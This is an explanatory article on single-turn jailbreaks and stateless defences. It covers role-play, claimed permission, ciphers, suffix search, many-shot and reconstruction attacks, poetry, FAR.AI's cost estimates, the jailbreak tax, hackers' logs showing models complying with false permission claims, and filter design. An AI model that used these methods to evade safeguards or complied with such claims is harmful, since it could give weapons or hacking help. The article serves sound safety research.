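# Single-turn jailbreaks of language models and defences that keep no conversation history

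## What turns, requests and stateless safeguards are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards should block. A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that run large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, want them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. People who want that help, and researchers testing whether such people could get it, look for wordings that get past the safeguards.

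Providers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model itself on examples of requests it should turn down, until refusing them is part of how it normally answers. They also add filters, which are separate and usually smaller programs (classifiers) that sort text into allowed and disallowed. An input filter checks what the user sent, and an output filter checks what the model wrote. Other monitors check the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, because these can show signs of a harmful answer before it appears as text. Finally, providers can check accounts and restrict or ban those that repeatedly make disallowed requests.

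OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several safeguards around a single model. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which blocks the reply if it belongs to a forbidden class. Classifiers on the main model's activations can hold back the output while another check runs. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get a deeper review, sometimes by a person.

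Published jailbreak results can apply to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards, and a prompt that gets past the model alone might still fail against the service. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training of the model itself. The system card reports some jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production, and others on the model with its safeguards.

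### What the model receives on each call

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A request is one call to the model, containing everything the model reads for that call. In a chat window the two look the same.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the capital of Peru is, then how many people live there, then whether it is on the coast. That makes three turns. On the first call, the app sends the model one message, the question about Peru. On the second, it sends three: the first question, the model's answer (Lima) and the new question. On the third, it sends five. The model can interpret "it" as Lima because the earlier messages contain the name. If the app sent only the last question, the model could not tell which city the user meant.

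This is because answering a question does not change the model. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, are the same on the next call, and nothing from the previous turn carries over unless the text comes back. (Providers do cache some of the computation, but that only saves redoing work on text that is still part of the input.) Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for attacks that run over several turns, write this as

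$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where the model $\mathcal{M}$ produces the reply $r_t$ from the new prompt $q_t$ and the history $H_{t-1}$, meaning all the earlier prompts and replies in the conversation.

Somebody has to keep that history, and by default it is the caller: the app or program that uses the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that the interface is stateless by default and that they should send the full conversation each time. In its developer guide OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless". Earlier turns that arrive this way are client-supplied history. (The caller can also write the model's side of it, which makes a forged history possible.)

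Both companies will store the conversation if the developer prefers. Anthropic's *Release notes* announce a test version of this for 2 November 2026, in which a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets a developer chain a new request to an old one. The company then supplies the transcript instead of the developer, but the earlier turns still go into the model, and OpenAI bills their tokens as input on every call.

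### How much a safeguard can see

A stateless safeguard bases its decisions only on the current request and the reply to it. A stateful safeguard also uses stored information about earlier requests.

A stateless safeguard can read a whole conversation if each request includes the earlier turns, as it does in an ordinary chat. The third request, for example, contains the first two turns, so a filter can check them without having stored anything. The research literature sometimes treats "stateless" as if it meant "sees only the last message". *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a stateful defence, defines a stateless defence as one whose decision does not depend on any earlier query, and then describes such defences as blind to harmful intent that an attacker spreads over several turns. That description is right only if each turn arrives as a separate request without the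 earlier ones.

So how much text a safeguard can read is a separate matter from whether it stores anything. Four spans are worth keeping apart.

The narrowest span a safeguard can check is one message, usually the user's latest. Filtering a single message takes little compute, but the filter, like the model, would be unable to tell what "it" refers to in "is it on the coast?" without the earlier turns. The next span is one request, including the conversation history sent with it. A safeguard can work at either span without storing anything. For instance, an exchange classifier judges the model's reply together with the prompt that produced it, and can also read the earlier turns if the request contains them.

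All the requests from one account form a wider span, and to examine them together the provider needs storage and a way to tell users apart. Telling users apart is hard because an account may belong to a company with thousands of customers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that such companies attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled form of the end user's name or email address that stays the same over time. If suspicious cybersecurity traffic crosses a threshold, OpenAI can use the identifiers to cut off a single user, but without them it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation.

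The widest span is all the traffic of a service, from everybody. Sun and colleagues work at this span and assume the worst case, in which requests from all users arrive mixed together and no label on them can be trusted. Their concern is the decomposition attack, where someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. (A small trap for anyone who reads both papers: Sun and colleagues also write $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ for the history, but theirs is every query the service has ever received, and the one in *MT-JailBench* is a single conversation.)

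OpenAI has a monitor, separate from its defences against misuse, that illustrates what a safeguard loses without storage. The monitor looks for AI agents acting outside their user's instructions, and some requests reach it without a persistent conversation identifier. It still checks each of these requests and can raise an alert, but it cannot link them into one sequence of actions or automatically pause the conversation.

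### One turn is not one attempt

A single-turn attack is a jailbreak that achieves its whole effect with one prompt and one reply. A multi-turn attack builds up over several turns and adapts to the model's replies. The distinction depends on the number of turns in the successful attack, regardless of the search that led to it. If someone sends ten thousand variants of a prompt, each in a fresh conversation, before one works, that one is still a single-turn attack, and the next person can use it without repeating the search.

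Finding an attack can be much harder than using one that is already known. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that the paper counts as high-risk, which took 30 hours to find, so the success rate was about one in 198,000 attempts. To count as high-risk, an attack had to get the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a score for detail at least half that of an unguarded model. The rate of one in 198,000 therefore doesn't measure how often the attack works for someone who already has it.

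An attack like this comes close to a universal jailbreak, which is one reusable strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Studies set the threshold differently. OpenAI requires only that the strategy succeed across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier definition that requires answers to a majority of the target questions, but their main result is that no red-teamer found a jailbreak that answered all eight at the required level of detail. The high-risk attack still looks universal by the majority standard.

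### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful tasks, on which the attack gets the forbidden help. Having two definitions causes much confusion. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the rate as typically a proportion of attempts. Zhang and colleagues instead count tasks, reporting the percentage of 159 harmful behaviours for which the attack got a satisfactory answer from the model.

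A hypothetical test shows the difference. A tester picks four forbidden tasks and holds five conversations about each, with two prompts in each conversation. The model complies once in each of three conversations about the first task, and once in a conversation about the second.

| Unit | Successes | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Conversation | 4 | 20 | 20% |
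| Task | 2 | 4 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. If the tester had held only one conversation per task, and none of the successes had come in the first conversation, the result would have been 0%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in published work. An earlier paper had reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one, on the same model. The new attack got 392 replies to each harmful prompt and scored a success if the best of them was harmful. The established attack got one reply. Models choose their words partly at random, so repeated tries can succeed where one fails, and if a single try has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

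$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also took a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and simply sent each one 50 times, with no jailbreak at all, to a small Llama 2 model from Meta that they had set to choose its words very randomly. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. (Some of that is the fault of the prompts. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and it's hard to see what harm an answer would do.)

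OpenAI's score for multi-turn attacks depends on the number of attempts allowed. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Readers can therefore infer little from a score at a large n about how the model does against one attempt.

There is also the matter of who decides that an attack succeeded. Usually it is another program, the judge, and judges make mistakes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate will on average be

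$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures gives the 60%; one with 76% and 16% gives the 46%. The systems are equally safe, and the gap comes entirely from the judge.

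### False positives

A safeguard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so an evaluation also needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless traffic that the safeguard blocks. Even a low rate matters, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Sun and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.2% for their defence. At exactly 0.2%, a service would block 2,000 of every million harmless requests.

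The unit can shift here as well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's system, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. For the newest version Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of queries in live traffic, and they set the two figures side by side as an improvement. One counts conversations and the other queries. Their own comparison of systems is better evidence, and there the older design refuses 0.073% of production queries, so the improvement is real but a good deal smaller. (Strictly, these are refusal rates. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, in which case the number of false positives is lower still.)

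### Three views on where to look

On the exchange view, a safeguard should judge each reply together with its prompt, because a harmful answer has to appear in some reply. On the conversation view, it should judge all the turns together, because an attacker can build up to a harmful answer through steps that each look innocent. On the traffic view, it should connect requests across an account or a whole service, because an attacker can spread a harmful task over conversations that are each harmless.

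## Attacks that succeed within a single prompt

A single-prompt attack has to get past every safeguard at once, with no earlier reply to build on. Most methods go back to papers from 2023 and 2024. Attackers now combine them freely, and two prompts that look nothing alike can work for the same reason, so it helps to sort the methods by the weakness they exploit.

### Why one prompt can be enough

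Later papers still use the explanation of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues gave in 2023. According to the summary in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), jailbreaks succeed through either competing objectives or mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because companies train models both to follow users' instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, and these goals occasionally conflict. A plain request for a weapon recipe triggers a refusal. A role-play attack puts the same request inside a story and asks the model to stay in character, so refusing also means failing at an ordinary writing task that training has taught the model to do well. Shen and colleagues studied prompts of this kind in 2023. Claimed permission exploits the same conflict. A user might say they are a security tester working with the owner's consent.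 If that is true, the model should often help, but it usually can't check.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. A large model learns to read simple ciphers, rare languages and verse from its vast initial training text. The examples that teach it to refuse are far fewer, and mostly plain prose in common languages. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form but fail to recognise that it should refuse. Yuan and colleagues showed this with ciphers in 2024. Ciphers can also get past a separate filter if the filter is a smaller model that cannot decode them.

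A third family comes from automated search. In 2023 Zou and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a string of tokens to attach to a harmful request. For a request $x$, it tries to find the string $s$ that minimises

$$-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x, s),$$

where $y$ is the opening of a reply in which the model $\mathcal{M}$ agrees to help. Once a reply has begun by agreeing, the likeliest continuation is the answer itself. The program uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift that probability, so it needs a model whose weights are available. The strings often look like gibberish, and nobody chose them to exploit any particular weakness, which makes their success harder to explain than that of role-play. Liu and colleagues used a genetic search in the same year, which breeds new prompts from the more successful old ones.

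Newer searches can work without access to the model's weights. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Davies and colleagues published in 2026, repeatedly queries a system protected by a classifier and uses the responses to improve a prefix that gets requests past it. Zhu and colleagues found 135 working prefixes in one run against Anthropic's classifiers. Each prefix counts as a single-turn attack, even though finding it takes many queries.

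Long prompts make a different attack possible. The attacker fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. Models continue patterns in the text in front of them, which is also how people teach them a new task from a few examples. Researchers at Anthropic described the attack in 2024 as many-shot jailbreaking, after models became able to read very long inputs. (Somebody with access to the API can also plant the examples as forged earlier turns.)

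The remaining attacks mainly target the filters around the model. Cunningham and colleagues describe two that got past the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through a long harmless text, such as computer code, and has the model reassemble them. An input filter then finds no passage that looks dangerous. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Someone who reads only the reply may see nothing wrong, because the key to the disguise is in the prompt. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and reply together, which makes the disguise harder to maintain.

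These families of attacks overlap. A role-play prompt can contain a request written in cipher, and a reconstruction attack often must also disguise the reply, because the output filter would otherwise catch it.

### Harmful requests in verse

In November 2025, researchers tested whether a change of style alone could get models to answer harmful requests. They gave 25 models requests written as poems, each in a single prompt. The poems they wrote by hand got an unsafe answer 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the time from some providers' models. They also took 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and had a language model turn them into verse with one standard instruction. The converted prompts succeeded about 43% of the time.

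The result for machine-made poems is more useful because each poem has a prose original to compare it with. In the most extreme case, verse raised the success rate 18-fold. Because the rate for verse cannot exceed 100%, the prose can have succeeded at most 5.6% of the time. The gap between 62% for the hand-written poems and 43% for the machine-made ones is harder to interpret, because the hand-written poems may be better poems but also carry different requests.

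Three open-weight language models judged the answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers checked a sample of those verdicts against human labels. An answer can count as unsafe even if it is of little use to anyone, so the 62% figure measures how often refusals failed and may overstate how often an attacker would get real help. Even so, the judges' errors would have to differ greatly between verse and prose to explain an 18-fold gap. The effect also appeared across subjects as different as weapons, manipulation and cyberattacks, as one would expect if the weakness lies in the form of the request. A Portuguese follow-up, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), connects the result to Wei and colleagues' explanation that safeguards trained to recognise harmful intent in instructional prose fail to recognise it in other styles.

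### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The largest recent comparison of models comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran tests in July 2026 to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four flagship models: Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI).

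The team started from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as role-play or a document for the model to complete. Others add to a strategy, for example with a false claim of authority, or change the form of the text, for example by encoding it. The blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand.

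Each combination then went through up to three rounds of testing, separately for each model and each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). It first had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in the domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Those that passed both rounds were tested on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues count an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of that set in at least one domain. The first round alone required 240,000 prompts (1,500 combinations × 40 requests × four models), which is consistent with the "several hundred thousand" in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

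| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

Almost all the successes depended on a jailbreak. Without one, and with ten tries per request, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. The expert's combinations were universal far more often than the random ones, at 77% compared with about 6% against Grok, and 46% compared with under 2% against Gemini. The expert relied on a small set of techniques with a good record, and mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more effectively.

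#### How to read the dollar figures

The $58 figure is the amount the team spent on testing Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They counted near-copies of one idea separately, which lowers the average. Timm and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak. For this estimate, they discount near-copies and assume that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and pays for a test on 103 only if it does well.

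| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The choice of method sometimes makes a large difference. FAR.AI's announcement gives the cost for Grok in the cyber domain as $24, compared with $206 here. The announcement also says $58 is enough for an attack that works in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and its $58 figure is the cost of success in at least one domain.

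The $14,000 figure for the two stronger models is a statistical bound. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would succeed (the rule of three), and the highest plausible success rate gives a minimum cost. Oddly, Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and for one who runs the full test on all of them, yet screening cuts the cost for Grok in the chemical domain from $719 to $102. An attacker who screens might therefore search the same number of candidates for much less. This doesn't affect the ranking of the models, which stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

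For a reply to count as a success, three automated graders had to agree that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. With those error rates, an attack that worked every time would score about 76% on average, only just above the threshold, so the team probably undercounted universal jailbreaks.

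The graders missed a third of the successes in biology, so a perfect attack would score 67% and fail. The lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini may therefore be a result of grading errors. These errors probably don't fully explain it, since the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 under the same rules. Both companies' services also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, and far fewer in most other domains. The companies have probably put more effort into protecting biology.

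#### What the test leaves out

Some of these attacks added a scripted follow-up after the model's reply, such as a request for more detail, so they were not single-turn. Because the follow-up doesn't adapt to the reply, they fall between the two kinds of attack defined earlier. The headline counts don't separate them from attacks that used one prompt, so the leaderboard is good evidence about fixed, reusable attacks but somewhat weaker evidence about what one prompt can do.

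The team also left out every method that searches against a live target, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking and Zou and colleagues' method, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. These methods are the most likely to work against a well-defended model. The clean records of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that their developers can stop the common attacks and their combinations, which the other two companies had not done.

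FAR.AI planned to add models as they came out, but its published results cover only the models of July 2026. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers newer ones in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, has a rate of 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons. These rates are shares of attempts and combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

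### Benchmarks with one prompt per test

Older benchmarks come closer to a pure single-turn test, because they consist of fixed prompts that a tester sends once. Scale AI's *Fortress* has 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experienced red-teamers, and 500 of them are public. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime. Each comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains something an attacker could act on. Three language models answer the questions by majority vote. A reply's score is the percentage of yes answers, and the tested model's risk score is the average over all the prompts.

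The risk score is given as a percentage, but it isn't an attack success rate. A score of 50 could mean that the model fully answered half of the prompts or half-answered all of them. Half-answers could be much less dangerous if they leave out the hard part.

Scale AI also pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, to catch models that get a good score by refusing too much. In the September 2025 ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score among the models listed by name, at 13, but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16 and refused 7%. DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of the harmless prompts but had a risk score of 74. Newer versions don't always do better. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62, while the March version scored 55. The company that made a model is also a poor guide to its score, since OpenAI's models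 ranged from 16 to 59.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* measures how much worse a system does when somebody uses a jailbreak. It grades each of 39 systems twice on a five-step scale from poor to excellent, first on plain harmful prompts and then on the same kind of prompt with a jailbreak. With the jailbreak, 35 systems got a lower grade, six of them by two steps, and none got a higher one. No system's jailbreak grade was above "good". MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so the results describe the market as a whole but can't help anyone choose a product. Because each grade covers a range of results, the four systems whose grade didn't change may still have done worse with a jailbreak.

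Once a fixed prompt is public, developers can train against it, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with the test. FAR.AI's method was partly meant to avoid this problem. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do badly for the same reason, so they rebuilt each technique from its underlying idea. Scale AI keeps about half of its prompts private. Single-turn scores are also a poor guide to how models handle longer conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested models both ways and found large differences between single-turn and multi-turn results, in both directions.

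*Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index covering 56 models, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. The index combines a version of Scale AI's test with three other public tests and a new test of common adversarial techniques, and balances refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those have, and runs open-weight models locally with no filters. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but a gap between a closed and an open model may come from the filters and have little to do with how well either developer trained its model to refuse.

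### What disguise costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards may still produce a poor answer. A model that has to decode a cipher, reassemble a scattered question and reply in code words can lose track of the problem. Researchers call this drop in answer quality the jailbreak tax, and measure it by applying the jailbreak to harmless exam questions with known answers.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks, which scattered the request and disguised the reply, affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the first attack left the model only a little better than chance. Because one disguise lowered the score much less than the other, Cunningham and colleagues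 concluded that attackers can probably find disguises that lower it even less.

Two papers disagree on whether more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91%, and more capable models fared no better. It also found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much ability the model lost. Only two of its attacks consistently left the model's abilities intact. One was many-shot, which makes sense because it needs no decoding.

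A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from decoding, because a model must read a question correctly to answer it, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The jailbroken model's score may matter more to an attacker than the loss. On every set of questions, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning still beat Sonnet 4.5 without any jailbreak.

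For current models this newer result is the better guide. The models are stronger, and most of the attacks came from experienced red-teamers who had developed them against real safeguards. For each attack the team also tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, much as a determined attacker would. (Five of the ten use a second turn, so the result isn't purely about single prompts.)

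The tax remains for some kinds of work, however. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs reasoning, and 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge, which needs only recall. It also rose with the length of the jailbreak. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much disguising a request reduces the quality of a long and exact set of instructions.

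Attacks that leave the question unchanged reduce the model's ability the least. Zhu and colleagues compared attacks on three Claude models by how well they got 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers and how much they reduced the model's ability.

| Attack | Requests the classifier let through | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | under 5% |
| An injected instruction aimed at the classifier | 84% on two of three models | 10–14% |
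| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |

Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier. Boundary Point Jailbreaking probably does so little harm to answer quality because its prefix misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the prefix and answer normally. Making the prefix better at evasion didn't make the answers worse. These rates count requests that the classifier failed to block, and the model could still have refused some of them. Even so, the results weaken the hope that anyone who gets past a strong filter will get only a muddled answer.

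A success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how bad a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a rating scale for jailbreaks modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use. A cipher that ruins the answer would then rank below a short prefix that leaves it intact, even if both got past the filter equally often.

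### What real attackers type

Researchers have reasons to look for ingenious attacks, but people with a practical goal may stop at the first one that works. Limited evidence suggests that this is often a very simple attack.

The best evidence comes from attackers' own prompt histories. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, studied histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The hackers had been using coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, to write attack software and look for vulnerabilities. Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) reports no sophisticated encoding or other extensive evasion. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, "and the model complied", according to the analysis as quoted in IT Brew's *What’s the answer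 when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* Some said they were taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software.

Claiming to have permission works especially well for hacking requests, because professional testers make the same requests and claims every day, and a model that refused them all would be useless for defence. Innocent reasons for wanting a working nerve agent are much harder to think of, so the same trick may not work as well there. FAR.AI's results also suggest that a company can make simple attacks fail with enough effort, since none of the 1,500 combinations was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, including cyber.

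The logs have other limits. They come from hackers careless enough to expose them, who may also be less likely to use elaborate disguises, and they give no overall success rate. Some of the hackers used decomposition attacks as well as single prompts, spreading their projects across sessions and files, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes.

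A much larger dataset seems to support the same conclusion. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million real conversations with chatbots, including some from hacking conferences, and analysed about 104,000 of them. They measured complexity in a dozen ways, such as the variety of words and how far a text can be compressed, and found hardly any difference between jailbreaks and ordinary chats. The clearest difference was that users wrote slightly longer messages in successful jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues concluded that ordinary users do not get past a certain level of sophistication, and that talk of an arms race is exaggerated.

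Their way of finding jailbreaks makes that conclusion much weaker than the size of the data suggests. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic. This test would count an exchange of insults and might miss a polite request for a bomb recipe. A request in cipher contains no toxic words the software could detect, so a successful cipher attack could easily have been counted as a normal conversation. The data also date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when safeguards were weaker and users had less need to disguise their requests.

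## The case for judging each exchange on its own

Role-plays, ciphers, poems and gibberish prefixes have little in common as prompts, but when they work, they all produce a reply that contains the forbidden help. There are far more ways to ask for a nerve agent recipe than to write a useful one, because the recipe has to name the right ingredients, amounts and steps. A safeguard that examines each reply together with its prompt can therefore check for the recipe itself, however the attacker got the model to write it.

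The same reasoning covers long conversations. Suppose someone spends twenty turns wearing down a model's reluctance. The twentieth reply still has to contain the help, and a classifier can block that reply even if it has no record of the other nineteen. (Decomposition attacks are the exception, because no single reply contains the help, and the traffic view starts from them.)

A safeguard that judges each exchange on its own needs no stored user data, so a provider can give the same protection to a hospital that forbids it to keep records and to someone who opened an account a minute ago. It can also stop the first attempt, whereas a safeguard that looks for patterns across requests has to let a few through before there is a pattern to find.

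Providers use several layers of safeguards, and the exchange view holds that they should rely mainly on the layer that judges each exchange on its own. Much of the case for this view comes from how simpler defences failed.

### Refusal training

Training a model to refuse adds no cost per request, and the model can bring everything it knows to the decision. It is also the defence that attackers get past most easily. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's study of January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried a set of jailbreaks on a Claude model with and without classifiers around it, having kept those jailbreaks out of the classifiers' training data. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95%. (Anthropic also gives the result the other way round, as a fall in the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.)

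Models from late 2025 had the same weakness. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) targeted the classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They first had to get past the models' own refusals, and a simple human-written jailbreak was enough to do so.

A newer form of refusal training teaches the model to recall written safety rules in its reasoning before it answers, and to work out whether the request breaks them. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. This training should help most with mismatched generalisation, because a model that has decoded a cipher in its reasoning can apply the rules to the plain request. It should help less with claimed permission, which the model still can't check.

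Reasoning alone is not enough. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, attacked the chat products of Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, most of which were running reasoning models. They encoded a known jailbreak and had the model decode and follow it. This got harmful answers to all 12 test requests on three products and to 11 on Mistral's. Some models also wrote harmful material in their visible reasoning when the product withheld the final answer, so a provider that shows users the reasoning has to guard that text as well. It's unclear how much training these models had in reasoning about safety rules, so the result is weaker evidence against deliberative alignment than against reasoning in general.

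The more fundamental problem with refusal training is that the same model must both help and refuse, and these objectives compete. A separate classifier has only one task, so it is harder to divert.

### Filters on the prompt

An input filter reads the prompt before the model writes anything, so a blocked request uses almost no compute. The provider can also retrain the filter when a new attack appears, without changing the main model. But the filter has to be small and fast, because it runs on every request while the user waits.

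Small filters miss many jailbreaks. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts past two free filters. Meta's Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, let 34% through, and Google's ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let 79% through. When the team encoded the prompts in five ways, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%.

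A better filter can catch encoded prompts if it has enough time. Fairoze and colleagues tested 14 filters on 4,000 attack prompts (100 harmful requests, each combined with 40 jailbreaks). DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model used as a filter, detected all of the encoded attacks but took 70 times as long as the fast classifiers. They use this result to distinguish filters that can't decode a given cipher, however long they run, from filters that could decode it but don't have the time. A developer can fix the first problem with more training, but training doesn't reduce the time needed to decode every suspicious prompt. Providers can't simply ban encoded text either, because programmers, students and puzzle fans often send it.

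Even with ample time, a filter that checks only the prompt often can't determine what the answer will contain. A question about how nerve agents act on the body could get a textbook paragraph or an answer that drifts into how to make them.

### Filters on the reply

An output filter checks what the model actually wrote, so it doesn't have to guess from the prompt what the reply will be. Many tricks don't work on it, because a false claim of authority, a hundred invented dialogues or a string of gibberish would all be in the prompt, and the reply is usually plain text. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier dealt with many common universal jailbreaks for this reason.

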